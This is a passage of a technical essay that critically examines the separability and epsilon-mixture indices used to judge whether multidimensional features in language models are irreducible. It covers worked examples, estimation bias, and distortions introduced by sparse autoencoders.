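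The softening doesn't resolve the case of the Gaussian cloud. Its mutual information is zero at every angle, so there is no evidence for any particular pair of features. If a network stored a truly two-dimensional quantity with a round Gaussian distribution, S would still be zero. Theis deals with this in subspace analysis by setting the whole Gaussian portion aside and leaving its internal split undetermined. An interpretability researcher could do the same by plotting mutual information against angle. A single sharp dip to zero identifies two features. If the curve is flat at zero, it doesn't favour any axes, and "undetermined" would be a more accurate label than "reducible".

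### Independent features that are not perpendicular

S allows only rotations, which preserve the angles between directions. Suppose a network stores two independent features along directions 60 degrees apart, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The points fill a parallelogram. Perpendicular axes can line up with one of the directions but not both, so at every angle at least one feature contributes to both coordinates. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, the coordinates are therefore never independent. The best angle puts one axis along one of the features and still leaves 0.36 bits of mutual information between the coordinates. This is more than the 0.21 bits of the irreducible disc, even though the two features are independent.

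Whitening repairs this by linearly transforming the cloud so that it has the same variance in every direction and no correlations. Pavan and Miranda demonstrate it on two independent, uniformly distributed signals. Mixing them skews the square of points into a parallelogram, and whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, though usually a tilted one. This happens because any linear map from independent signals of equal variance to uncorrelated outputs of equal variance must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. After whitening, a rotation is therefore enough to separate the signals, and S drops to zero.

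Whitening can't make a separable feature inseparable. If two groups of coordinates are independent, they are also uncorrelated, so whitening rescales each group separately and leaves them independent. However, whitening stretches low-variance directions the most, and these may contain little but noise.

There is also an argument for leaving S as it is. Under the multidimensional superposition hypothesis, separate features occupy nearly perpendicular directions, so a large overlap between two directions is a sign that they belong together. If the dot product of the two unit vectors is at most 0.1, as in the earlier example of 84 degrees, the same two uniform features have an S of at most 0.07 bits.

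I find this only partly convincing as a general defence would require the hypothesis that the test is meant to support.

That matters in practice because Engels and colleagues search for multidimensional features by grouping latents whose dictionary vectors point in similar directions. This tends to group strongly overlapping directions, for which the restriction to rotations causes the most trouble. A linear probe can read one feature without interference from another, even when their directions aren't perpendicular, by measuring along the direction perpendicular to the other feature.

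### A shared intensity

Let a and b be independent fair coins with values 1 and −1, and let a third independent fair coin set an intensity r to 1 or 2. The network stores the pair (ra, rb). Each coordinate has four equally likely values, for an entropy of 2 bits, and the eight possible points have a joint entropy of 3 bits. The mutual information between the coordinates is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit, and no rotation reduces it.

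That bit of information is entirely about r. If the first coordinate is 2, the second must be 2 or −2, but its sign is as uncertain as before. The Student-t cloud has a smoother version of this dependence, since it consists of two independent Gaussian features multiplied by a shared random factor.

Shared intensities occur in language models. In the GPT-2 clusters that contain the weekday, month and year circles, Engels and colleagues found that the first principal component is usually an "intensity" direction, which shows up as the radius of the circle. They suggest the whole structure is best thought of as a cone. If two independent features shared such an intensity, they would look dependent in every plane that contained both.

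Mathematical linearity, under which a longer vector means a more intense feature, supports the verdict, because two coordinates that always grow and shrink together then behave like one feature with one intensity. This defence is weaker if the common factor comes from elsewhere. For example, if something made the entire activation larger on some tokens, all the features active on those tokens would grow together, even unrelated ones.

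A better test compares only points of similar intensity. In the coin example, fixing r at 1 or at 2 leaves two independent coins, with zero mutual information. The measure of intensity must come from outside the plane, for instance from the first principal component. Points at a fixed distance from the origin within the plane lie on a circle, so grouping points by that distance would make even two independent Gaussian features dependent. Dividing every point by its own length causes the same problem.

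### Distinct concepts that correlate in text

S depends on how often combinations of values occur in the texts, so it can't be used to distinguish a link inside the network from a coincidence of geography. In the invented table of place names given earlier, north–south and east–west position had a mutual information of 0.28 bits. If a network stores their combinations as the corners of a square, rotating the axes to the diagonals raises the mutual information to 0.72 bits. S is therefore 0.28 bits, again higher than for the disc, even though the two facts are separate and the network stores them in perpendicular directions.

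Correlation can also mislead in the opposite direction. If latitude and longitude were jointly Gaussian, correlated and equally variable, rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give two independent coordinates, and S would be zero. The feature would be correctly classified as separable, but its independent parts would run from south-west to north-east and from south-east to north-west, so they would be the wrong features instead of latitude and longitude.

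A researcher who knows what the concepts are can rebalance the data. Counting each north-west and south-east place four times makes all four combinations equally common, which reduces S to zero. This works only if every combination occurs in the data. For example, if no text mentions both "poodle" and "greyhound", no weighting can make them independent.

Rebalancing also requires labels that come from outside the cloud. Without them, one could reweight a Student-t cloud to make its coordinates independent along any axes, since the cloud covers the whole plane, and the test would no longer exclude anything. Requiring labels gives up one advantage of S, which is that it needs none. Engels and colleagues list as a limitation that their definitions are purely statistical and don't involve intervening on the network.

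### Leaving out the inactive inputs

Because the definition covers only active inputs, Engels and colleagues ignore every input on which all the latents in a group are zero. This keeps sparse features from counting as mixtures, but it makes otherwise independent features statistically dependent within the remaining inputs.

Take two independent on-off features, each on for half of the inputs. The four combinations (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely, and the mutual information is zero. Now drop (0, 0). Three combinations remain, each with probability 1/3, so the joint entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Each feature is on in two of the three, for an entropy of 0.918 bits. The mutual information is

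0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585 = 0.252 bits.

No other angle gives a lower value, so S is about 0.25 bits. The features are dependent because the data contains no inputs where both are off, so if the first is off, the second must be on. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

On a 4 × 4 grid, a perfect circle has exactly the same S score as two unrelated switches. This is because, in each quarter of the grid, the circle passes through three of the four cells with equal probability and misses the one nearest the centre.

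S depends on how often the features are on. If each is on for a quarter of the inputs, S rises to 0.52 bits. If each is on for a tenth, S falls to 0.30 bits, because hardly any inputs have both features on and nearly all the points sit at (0, 1) or (1, 0). The best axes are then parallel and perpendicular to the line through those two points.

All of these cases are reducible under the mixture condition. Even when each feature is on half the time, the line through any two of the three remaining points contains two thirds of the probability, so the pair is reducible as a mixture, although S alone suggests otherwise.

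For features with graded strengths, a researcher can also choose a different selection rule. Keeping every input where at least one of the two features is active removes only the combinations where both are inactive, which makes the features dependent. A rule that requires both to be active applies a separate condition to each, so features that were independent before the selection remain independent after it. A researcher could apply this rule at each candidate angle by dropping the points close to either axis, but this would discard most of the data when the features are sparse.

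## Mixtures: when part of a feature lies in a thinner piece

The mixture condition is meant to identify features that share a subspace but never occur together. The three features from the earlier example, with directions 120 degrees apart in one plane, meet this condition if each text activates only one of them. Every point then lies on one of three rays. If the features are equally common, the line along any ray contains a third of the points, so the plane is a mixture with w = 1/3.

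In the first version of their preprint, Engels and colleagues gave an example from real text, a one-hot encoding of the current token's language. A token is rarely in both French and Korean.

### Every atom makes a feature a mixture

An atom is a single point with positive probability. In a plane, any line through an atom contains a positive share of the distribution. If some of the distribution lies off that line, the feature is a mixture.

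Every multidimensional feature with finitely many values is therefore reducible. If all the values lie in one flat piece, the feature is separable; otherwise it is a mixture. Even the seven weekdays, stored as seven exact and equally common points on a circle, would be a mixture with w = 2/7, because a line can pass through any two of them.

A real language model reads a limited number of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and any function of those inputs takes finitely many values. Taken literally, the strict definition therefore makes every multidimensional feature of a real model reducible, and a truly continuous circle is only an idealisation.

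The strict condition treats a line that holds half the points the same as a line that holds a billionth of them. It is also too sensitive to noise. If smooth noise pushes every "poodle" point slightly off its line, no line holds a positive share of the points, and the idealised dog plane no longer counts as a mixture. A usable score has to measure the size of the share and allow the line some thickness.

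### The epsilon-mixture index

The epsilon-mixture index does both:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ).

The vector v is a direction in the feature's own space, and the dot product v·f gives the position of a point f along it. The points where v·f + c equals zero form a flat piece perpendicular to v, which is a line when the feature is two-dimensional. The offset c determines where along v that piece lies.

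If v has length 1, then |v·f + c| is a point's distance from the line. The square root is the root mean square of this distance over the whole distribution. The condition selects a band around the line whose half-width is ε times the root-mean-square distance. P is the share of the feature's active inputs that fall in the band. M is the largest share that any choice of v and c can achieve, and finding it in practice takes a numerical search. A high M means the feature is close to a mixture.

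Without the root-mean-square scaling, M would be meaningless, because multiplying v and c by a small enough number would bring every point within a fixed tolerance. With the scaling, both sides of the inequality shrink together. The scaling also keeps M the same if a network stores the same feature at twice the size.

*Notes on Geometry Papers* calculates M for its example of two exclusive directions, split 60 to 40. If v points along the less common direction and c is 0, v·f is about 0 for 60 percent of tokens and about 1 for the other 40 percent, so M is about 0.60. The root-mean-square value of v·f is √0.4, or about 0.63, so with ε = 0.1 the band extends 0.063 on either side of the line v·f = 0. A token in the larger group can therefore have a component of up to 0.063 along the other direction and still count toward M.

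If the entire distribution lies exactly on one line, centring the band on that line makes both sides of the inequality zero. The inequality is strict, so the band scores zero. This case must therefore be identified with the separability index, and the strict mixture formula also excludes it by ruling out w = 1.

### A Gaussian cloud scores 0.08 and a perfect circle 0.22

The projection of a Gaussian cloud onto any direction is also Gaussian, so the choice of v doesn't matter. With ε = 0.1, the best band contains the points whose projections lie within 0.1 standard deviations of the mean, which is a share of 0.080 for a normal distribution. This holds for round and elongated clouds in any number of dimensions.

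For a perfect circle of radius 1, v doesn't matter either, but where the band lies does. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1/2, so a band through the centre has half-width 0.1 × √0.5 = 0.071. It crosses the circle almost at right angles in two places and contains only 0.045 of the points.

The best band lies at the rim, where the circle runs nearly parallel to it. Let h be the half-width, and place the outer edge of the band at the rim, so that the centre of the band is 1 − h from the centre of the circle. The definition of M then requires

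h = 0.1 × √(0.5 + (1 − h)²),

which gives h = 0.113. The band covers horizontal coordinates from 0.773 to 1. On the circle, these belong to the points within 39.4 degrees of the rightmost one, an arc of 78.7 degrees out of 360, so M is 0.219. Moving the band inwards loses the dense part at the rim, and moving it outwards wastes width on empty space.

The irreducible circle therefore has an M nearly three times as high as that of the reducible Gaussian cloud. A low M means only that no thin band holds many of the points, which is also true of a shapeless cloud. Identifying a circle requires both M and S, because S is infinite for the circle and zero for the cloud.

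Engels and colleagues ran both indices on synthetic features. One had an M of 7.94 percent, almost exactly the Gaussian value at ε = 0.1. They judged it unlikely to be a mixture but probably separable. They also judged a score of 17.84 percent unlikely to indicate a mixture and 25.90 percent likely to indicate one. The perfect circle's 21.9 percent falls between these scores.

### Bands far from the mean are wider

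The width of the band depends on where it is, because M measures the scale from the band's own centre. Let σ be the standard deviation of v·f, and let d be the distance from its mean to the centre of the band. The average squared distance from any fixed point equals the variance plus the squared distance from the mean to that point, so

half-width = ε √(σ² + d²).

A band one standard deviation from the mean is therefore 41 percent wider than a band at the mean, and a band two standard deviations away is 2.2 times as wide. This favours thin pieces at the edge of a distribution over equally thin pieces near the middle.

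On the circle, the band at the rim is 60 percent wider than the band through the centre. If all bands were as wide as the central one, the rim band would still have the highest score, at 0.17 instead of 0.22.

In a filled disc, the best band lies about 0.61 of the radius away from the centre and holds 0.079 of the points. A band through the centre holds only 0.064, even though most of the disc's points lie near the middle in any given direction. As a result, an irreducible disc has nearly the same M as a separable Gaussian cloud.

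For a Gaussian cloud, the extra width almost exactly offsets the drop in density as the band moves a short distance from the mean. A band half a standard deviation off-centre holds 0.079 of the points, compared with 0.080 at the best position, so the search finds very little difference between bands near the mean.

The bias matters more when a plane contains clusters of unequal size. Suppose 90 percent of the points form one small round Gaussian cluster and 10 percent form another, with their centres 1 apart and a standard deviation of 0.05 within each. The overall mean is close to the large cluster, so a band centred there has a half-width of only 0.032 and catches 48 percent of that cluster. A band centred on the small cluster has a half-width of 0.095 and catches 94 percent of it. M is about 0.43, less than half of the 90 percent that one would read off a plot. (Scaling by the standard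 deviation alone would give both clusters the same width, and an analyst could make that change easily.)

Outliers cause a similar problem by stretching the scale. If 1 percent of the points in a round Gaussian cloud moved 30 standard deviations away in one direction, M would rise from 0.08 to about 0.25, even though the rest of the cloud would not change. For the same reason, a Student-t cloud with three degrees of freedom has an M of about 0.13. With two or fewer, its variance is infinite, so every band is infinitely wide and M is 1.

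### How the score depends on epsilon

The definition doesn't set a value for ε. A larger ε widens every band, so M either rises or stays the same. The table compares the Gaussian cloud and the circle with a plane that holds two mutually exclusive, equally common features, such as poodle and greyhound, whose strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| ε | Gaussian cloud | Perfect circle | Two exclusive features |
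|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

As ε shrinks, M falls at a different rate in each column. For a smooth cloud, a band half as wide holds about half as many points, so M is proportional to ε. For the circle, M is roughly 0.7 times the square root of ε, because the arc inside a thin band at the rim shrinks more slowly than the band. For the exclusive features, M approaches 0.5, the share of points that lie exactly on one line.

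A single value of M can't distinguish these cases reliably. The circle at ε = 0.05 and the Gaussian cloud at ε = 0.2 both score 0.16. Computing M at several values of ε to see whether it levels off would be more informative. Noise limits how small ε can usefully be, because it gives any real line some thickness. Once the band is thinner than the line, M falls towards zero for the exclusive features too.

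### What the index does not check

The strict definition requires the flat piece and the remainder to be disjoint, but M counts only the points inside a band and ignores those just outside it. In a Gaussian cloud, the best band holds 0.080 of the points and the next band of equal width holds 0.078, so the band is a slice through a continuous cloud. In the plane with two exclusive features, the best band holds 0.54 and the next one 0.04. Comparing neighbouring bands isn't part of M, but it would be an easy way to check whether a band contains a separate piece. A separate piece would also appear as a spike in a histogram of v·f.

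A low M also doesn't rule out a mixture. Suppose twenty equally common one-dimensional features share a plane, with only one active at a time, their directions evenly spaced and their strengths spread between 0 and 1. The best line contains one pair of opposite rays, or a tenth of the points. Other points near the origin also fall in the band around that line, which raises M to about 0.16, still lower than the score for a perfect circle.

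M also tests only for flat pieces with one dimension fewer than the whole feature. A smaller piece, such as a line in three-dimensional space, still contributes because it lies inside some plane, but M doesn't measure how many dimensions it has. For example, if three mutually exclusive, equally common features lie along three perpendicular axes, the plane through any two axes holds two thirds of the points. If a feature instead lies on a circle for two thirds of its inputs and on a line perpendicular to the circle's plane for the rest, the circle's plane also holds two thirds of the points. As ε shrinks, M approaches 2/3 in both cases, although the points in the first plane split into two lines and those in the second form an irreducible circle.

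Neither M nor the strict definition detects a mixture of curved pieces that share a flat space. Suppose a network stored the weekday on a small circle and the month on a larger circle around the same centre, in the same plane, and no text activated both. These would be two features that never co-occur, but each needs the whole plane, so neither lies in a thinner flat piece. The coordinates are also dependent however the axes are rotated. Under the definition, the two circles therefore count as one irreducible feature, and a researcher would have to notice the gap between them to tell them apart.

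### Is a simplex one feature or several?

Categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish raise a harder question than missing gaps. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argued that language models represent simple categorical concepts as simplices, with one corner for each category. A simplex generalises the triangle. Three corners make a triangle, four make a tetrahedron, and k corners that don't fit into fewer dimensions make a simplex of k − 1 dimensions. In the version published at ICLR 2025, Park and colleagues state the theory more generally, in terms of polytopes, and test it on more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

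Park and colleagues work mainly with unembedding vectors, which a model compares with its final activation to score each possible next token. Their simplex connects one estimated vector per category, but computing M requires a distribution of activations over many texts. They therefore haven't shown that a simplex is irreducible in the sense of Engels and colleagues. The two groups also use the word "representation" for different objects.

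There is still a good argument for treating the simplex as one feature. It represents a single variable, the kind of animal meant, whose values exclude one another. A poster by Park, Choe and colleagues includes a theorem that k categories form a simplex of k − 1 dimensions if, for every probability distribution over the categories, some context leads the model to that distribution. This takes k − 1 dimensions because the odds of each other category against the first determine all the probabilities, and these k − 1 odds must be free to vary separately. Removing any dimension would tie some of the odds together.

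This argument is strongest when the model is uncertain. A text may leave unclear whether the animal is a bird or a reptile, and the activation could then lie between the two corners. If the activations filled a triangle evenly, the feature would be irreducible for much the same reasons as a filled disc. Its M at ε = 0.1 would be about 0.15, compared with 0.67 if all the activations sat at the three corners in equal numbers.

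With several exclusive features, a flat piece can pass through all of those corners except one, so k equally common categories give an M of at least (k − 1)/k. Twenty categories at the corners of a simplex score 0.95, whereas the twenty exclusive features in a plane scored 0.16. The two sets are equally exclusive, so the difference comes entirely from the number of dimensions they occupy.

A regular simplex also carries no information about how the categories relate. Its corners are all equally far apart, so swapping the labels "bird" and "fish" would leave the shape unchanged, whereas swapping Monday and Thursday on the weekday circle would put the days in the wrong order. Even the framework of Park and colleagues begins with separate features. An ICLR 2025 talk by Choe, Veitch and colleagues on the same paper first gives each single feature, such as "is an animal", its own vector, then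 defines a category's polytope as the region spanned by its members' vectors. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) uses the same geometry to design an image classifier. Each concept equals its parent plus a difference vector that captures what distinguishes it from the parent, and the difference vectors of sibling concepts form a simplex. Here too, the natural units are the corners rather than the simplex.

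Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that finding a simplex reveals little about the network. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they reran the published code on five nonsense categories, each containing around a hundred unrelated objects, and these also formed a simplex. They got the same result for animal categories after replacing the model's unembedding vectors with random ones.

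They attribute this to the number of dimensions and to whitening, which Park and colleagues apply before measuring angles. Whitening pushes the vectors towards right angles. With six tokens in six dimensions, it makes them exactly perpendicular, so any invented hierarchy of categories satisfies the theory's predictions. With larger vocabularies, the vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular, but random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors is typically about 0.02.

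I think this objection succeeds against using the simplex alone as evidence that a network treats the categories as a unit, because a few vectors in a space that large will almost always be the corners of some simplex. The objection doesn't refute calling the simplex the representation of a category, since that is partly a matter of definition.

Training itself can produce simplices, however. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews earlier work on neural collapse, in which a classifier's final-layer representations of the categories converge to the corners of a simplex. Later studies found analogous geometry in language models by treating next-token prediction as a kind of classification. Convergence to the corners is a stronger finding than the existence of a simplex, because it concerns where individual representations end up. But if they do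 converge to the corners, each corner becomes an atom, and the result is a mixture under the criterion of Engels and colleagues.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, take a position between these. They consider the hierarchical geometry real and robust, but explain it by how often words appear near each other, without a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Words that are closer in the hierarchy co-occur more often, so the principal components of the word vectors separate broad groups first and finer ones later. They confirmed this pattern in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and also found it in Gemma's unembedding vectors.

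One example applies the mixture condition to seven words: organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish. In the idealised theory, the third and fourth principal components span a plane in which one direction separates flower from tree and a perpendicular direction separates bird from fish. The three general words (organism, plant and animal) are at the origin. The line through flower and tree therefore contains five of the seven words, and if each word counts once, M is 5/7, or about 0.71.

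The theory determines this plane but not the axes within it, so a plot may show flower, bird, tree and fish evenly spaced around the origin, rotated by any angle. The four points represent two unrelated contrasts, flower versus tree and bird versus fish, which never apply to the same word. Someone who had just seen the weekday circle might mistake them for a ring of four related categories.

When the activations for a set of categories stay at the corners of a simplex, I think the categories are better described as several exclusive features rather than one multidimensional feature, because the simplex adds only the fact that they exclude one another. I would reconsider if activations regularly fell between the corners, especially if their positions matched the probabilities the model assigns to each category.

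## Computing the two indices from data

Definition 3 takes a minimum and a maximum over a feature's true distribution, but researchers have only a finite sample from it. Engels and colleagues explain in an appendix how they estimate S and M from a set of points in a plane.

### A histogram for every angle

To estimate S, they proceed as follows:

1. Subtract the mean from every point, then rescale all the points by one factor so that their average squared distance from the centre is 2.
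2. Rotate the points by one of 1,000 angles.
3. Clip them to a 6 by 6 square centred on the origin.
4. Divide the square into 40 × 40 cells and record the share of points in each cell, p(a, b).
5. Add up the rows and columns to get p(a) and p(b), and compute the mutual information, Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].
6. Repeat for the other angles and keep the lowest value.

After the first step, the two coordinates have an average variance of 1. For a round cloud, the square therefore reaches three standard deviations from the centre in each direction, and if the cloud is Gaussian, only about 0.5 percent of its points fall outside. The appendix doesn't specify whether those points are moved to the edge or discarded. The 1,000 angles are close enough together, because even if they cover a full turn, each step moves a point at the edge of the square by only an eighth of a cell.

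The cells are 0.15 wide, which limits scores that are infinite in theory. After rescaling, a perfect circle has a radius of 1.41 and spans about 19 cells. Its S on this grid is about 2.5 bits.

Flat shapes score lower because both coordinates share one scale. An ellipse ten times as long as it is wide measures only 0.4 across after rescaling, less than three cells, and its S falls below 1 bit. The exact index is infinite for both the ellipse and the circle. Rescaling each principal component separately would give the two shapes the same score, but it would also magnify any direction that contains mostly noise.

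### Small samples inflate S

Even if the two coordinates are independent, some cells in a finite sample will by chance contain more points than the row and column totals predict, and others fewer. The formula for mutual information counts these deviations as dependence, so the estimate is too high on average.

The size of the error follows from a standard approximation. An entropy estimated from a histogram with m occupied cells and N points is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N) nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. Mutual information is the entropy of the rows plus the entropy of the columns minus the joint entropy, so the three errors combine to

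bias ≈ (occupied cells − rows − columns + 1) / (2N) nats.

With 800 occupied cells, 40 rows, 40 columns and 10,000 points, this upward bias is 721/20,000 = 0.036 nats, or about 0.05 bits. Taking the lowest of 1,000 estimates lowers S only slightly, because random variation between angles is typically about 0.003 bits in this example.

The bias depends on the shape as well as the sample size. A perfect circle passes through only 76 cells, so with 1,000 points its S is only 0.03 bits too high. A filled disc covers about 600 cells, so its bias is 0.04 bits with 10,000 points but roughly 0.4 bits with 1,000, which would raise its S from about 0.2 bits to 0.6. Small samples therefore make shapeless clouds look more like single features.

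This bias makes it hard to compare groups of latents, because some groups are active more often than others. Only active inputs count, so the same text yields many points for a common group and few for a rare one. If two groups have the same filled shape, the rarer one gets the higher S. The appendix gives neither the sample sizes nor a correction for this bias.

The simplest remedy is to draw the same number of points for every group. Another is to pair each horizontal coordinate with the vertical coordinate of a random other point. This shuffling destroys any dependence, so any remaining mutual information is due to chance. An S well above the shuffled value is therefore evidence of real dependence. But subtracting the shuffled value from S would overcorrect for a circle, because its shuffled points spread over the 400 cells of the surrounding square.

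### Estimating without a grid

In 2004, Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger published a way to estimate mutual information from nearest neighbours. For each point, one finds the distance r to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3 and the distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical differences. One then counts the points whose horizontal difference is below r, n_a, and the points whose vertical difference is below r, n_b. The estimate in nats is

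I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_a + 1) + ψ(n_b + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

If the coordinates are independent, the share of points close in both directions is about the product of the shares close in each, so k/N ≈ (n_a/N)(n_b/N) and the terms nearly cancel. If they are dependent, the neighbours cluster along the shape, so n_a and n_b are smaller than independence would predict and the estimate is positive.

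The nearest-neighbour method uses neighbourhoods that shrink where points are dense and grow where they are sparse, so it usually has much less bias than a fine grid when the coordinates are independent. It is less suited to circles, because their true mutual information is infinite and the estimate grows by about one bit each time the sample doubles. Exact repeats are also a problem because the distance to the nearest neighbour is then zero. A researcher has to add a little noise to separate the points, and the estimate depends on how much noise is added.

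A fixed grid with equal sample sizes seems safer for ranking groups of latents, but nearest neighbours are better for checking whether a filled cloud is separable.

### Searching for the best band

Gradient methods can't find the best band for M from the raw count of points, because a tiny movement of the band usually changes the count by zero and gives no direction in which to improve. Engels and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They maximise

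the average of σ((ε − D)/T),

where D is a point's distance from the centre line of the band, divided by the root mean square of that distance over all points. The number T is a temperature that controls how sharp the edge of the band is. With ε = 0.1, a point contributes the following amounts:

| Temperature | D = 0 | D = 0.1 | D = 0.2 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
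| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 1, even points far from the band contribute to the average and can pull the band toward them. At 0.01, the average is almost an exact count. Engels and colleagues lower the temperature linearly from 1 to 0 over 10,000 gradient steps, using a learning rate of 0.1 and all the points in every step. They then count the points in the final band using the original inequality. This takes about a minute for one synthetic dataset.

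The search can end at a band that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. M is then too low, and the feature looks less like a mixture than it is. This error is easy to check for in a plane, where a band has only a direction and an offset. A researcher can try 1,000 directions and slide the band across the points along each.

Sampling noise makes M too high. A central band with ε = 0.1 holds 8 percent of a Gaussian cloud, but in a sample of 100 points this share typically varies by 2.7 percentage points, and the search picks a band that happens to contain more points than expected. Both indices therefore tend to be too high for a rarely active group of latents, and the two errors push the verdict in opposite directions.

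### Four synthetic features and no cut-off

Engels and colleagues ran both procedures on four invented two-dimensional features, labelled a to d. Feature a consists of a cloud and two lines.

| Feature | M | Lowest mutual information | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, first version of the paper | 36.21% | At least 0.5 bits | Likely a mixture, likely not separable |
| a, last version of the paper | 63.96% | About 0.37 bits | Likely a mixture |
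| b | 17.84% | At least 0.5 bits | Likely neither |
| c | 7.94% | Below 0.5 bits | Likely separable |
| d | 25.90% | Below 0.5 bits | Likely both |

The figure labels d as an irreducible feature, but its caption describes d as likely to be both a mixture and separable, so the label appears to be a mistake.

The change in feature a has no published explanation. The appendices describe the two procedures in the same words in every version, and a draft in conference format still has the old score. Feature b kept its M of 17.84 percent throughout, which suggests that the change was in the points of feature a rather than the algorithm. A mix-up of units could explain the lower mutual information, since 0.37 nats equals 0.53 bits, but it would not explain the change in M. Both values of M are high enough to support the same conclusion.

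Neither index has a set cut-off. The search pseudocode includes a function, TestIrreducible, that accepts or rejects each group of latents, but Engels and colleagues don't specify which scores it should accept. In the captions, they treat 0.5 bits as the border between small and large mutual information, and their verdicts on b and d imply a border for M between 17.84 and 25.90 percent. They acknowledge that the indices give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility, and they use the scores to rank real groups.

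With a fixed threshold of 0.5 bits, whether a filled disc counts as separable would also depend on the sample size. In a large sample its score would fall below the threshold, but with 1,000 points the bias could raise it above. It would be more informative to compare each group's scores with those of a Gaussian cloud that has the same number of points and the same variances.

### Four planes in place of five dimensions

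Groups of latents often span more than two dimensions, where the grid method is infeasible. A rotation in five dimensions has ten angles, so trying 1,000 values for each would require 10³⁰ histograms, each with about 100 million cells.

Engels and colleagues instead find the principal components of a group's points and compute both indices in the four planes spanned by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. (Small groups have fewer planes.) They average each index across the planes and use the averages to approximate Definition 3.

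Averaging can hide a plane with a high score. If a circle in components 2 and 3 scores 2.5 bits and the other three planes score 0.1 bits each, the average is only 0.7 bits. The highest score would be a better guide when searching for circles. Testing only neighbouring components is less of a problem, because a circle varies equally in its two directions, so they normally rank next to each other. But a long, flat loop could have another component ranked between its two directions, and then none of the four planes would contain it.

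The planes can also give the wrong verdict. Suppose a network represents four exclusive, equally common categories by the corners of a slightly irregular tetrahedron:

(3, 2, 1), (3, −2, −1), (−3, 2, −1) and (−3, −2, 1).

The three coordinates are uncorrelated and have different variances, so they are the principal components. The points form the corners of a rectangle in the plane of the first two coordinates, which are independent. The same is true of the second and third. The average S is therefore zero, and the feature appears to consist of independent yes-or-no features.

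In three dimensions, however, any two coordinates determine the third, because the sign of each is the product of the other two signs. No rotation makes one coordinate independent of the other two, and the exact S is 0.81 bits. The feature is therefore not separable, but it is still reducible as a mixture of exclusive categories, because a plane through three corners contains three quarters of the points. The planar M also understates this fraction, at 0.5 instead of 0.75.

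Projection can also create dependence. For example, if three on-off features have equal strength and are stored in perpendicular directions, their eight combinations form the corners of a cube. If the features are slightly positively correlated, the first principal component runs along the cube's diagonal and measures how many of them are on. Components 2 and 3 span the plane perpendicular to that diagonal, where six corners project to a regular hexagon and the other two to its centre. S in this plane is about 1 bit, although the three features are almost independent.

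On a scatter plot, the result would look much like a ring with a separate intensity direction, which is how the weekday circle appears in GPT-2. The value of M is a warning sign here, because a line through the centre of the hexagon contains half of the points.

### The points come from a sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues apply the indices to partial reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, not to the network's own activations. For each group of latents, they run the autoencoder on every input, set the latents outside the group to zero and add up the contributions of those inside it.

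This removes other features that would add noise to the plane, and it defines when the feature is active. But the shape of the reconstructions also depends on how the autoencoder splits the representation among its latents.

Suppose the network stores a smooth circle and each latent responds to one stretch of it, an arrangement called tiling. If only one latent is active at a time, every reconstruction is a positive multiple of a single dictionary vector, so the reconstructed points lie on rays from the origin. Four latents at right angles produce a cross, with half of the points on each of its two lines. M is then 0.5, and the circle looks like a mixture, even though M is 0.22 for the original activations.

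Finer tiling does less harm. With twenty evenly spaced latents, the points stay so close to the circle that M is about 0.25.

The distortion also shrinks when neighbouring latents are active together, because their sum can fall between the rays. In a toy experiment, Engels and colleagues placed two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, drew each point from either circle with equal probability, and trained an autoencoder with 64 latents on the points. Each latent that remained in use lined up almost exactly with one of the planes. Grouping these latents by angle separated the two planes, and the partial reconstructions almost exactly recovered both circles.

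Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examined when tiling occurs. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on points from a circle of radius 1. The training loss fell as more latents tiled the circle, and levelled off only after dozens. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss could keep falling up to at least 10,000 latents.

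When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. In a plane, these four latents, with two active on most inputs, can reconstruct a circle closely. Michaud and colleagues consider a varying distance more realistic because the circles in GPT-2 also vary in radius.

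This arrangement still leaves a small artefact. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1, the best value for a latent is the coordinate minus 0.05, or zero if that is negative. On a circle of radius 1, about 3 percent of the reconstructed points therefore land exactly on the horizontal axis. Those points make the reconstruction a mixture under the strict definition, but they barely affect M.

Tiling can also keep rarer features from being tested at all. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a manifold, and adding latents to it kept reducing the loss, so an autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

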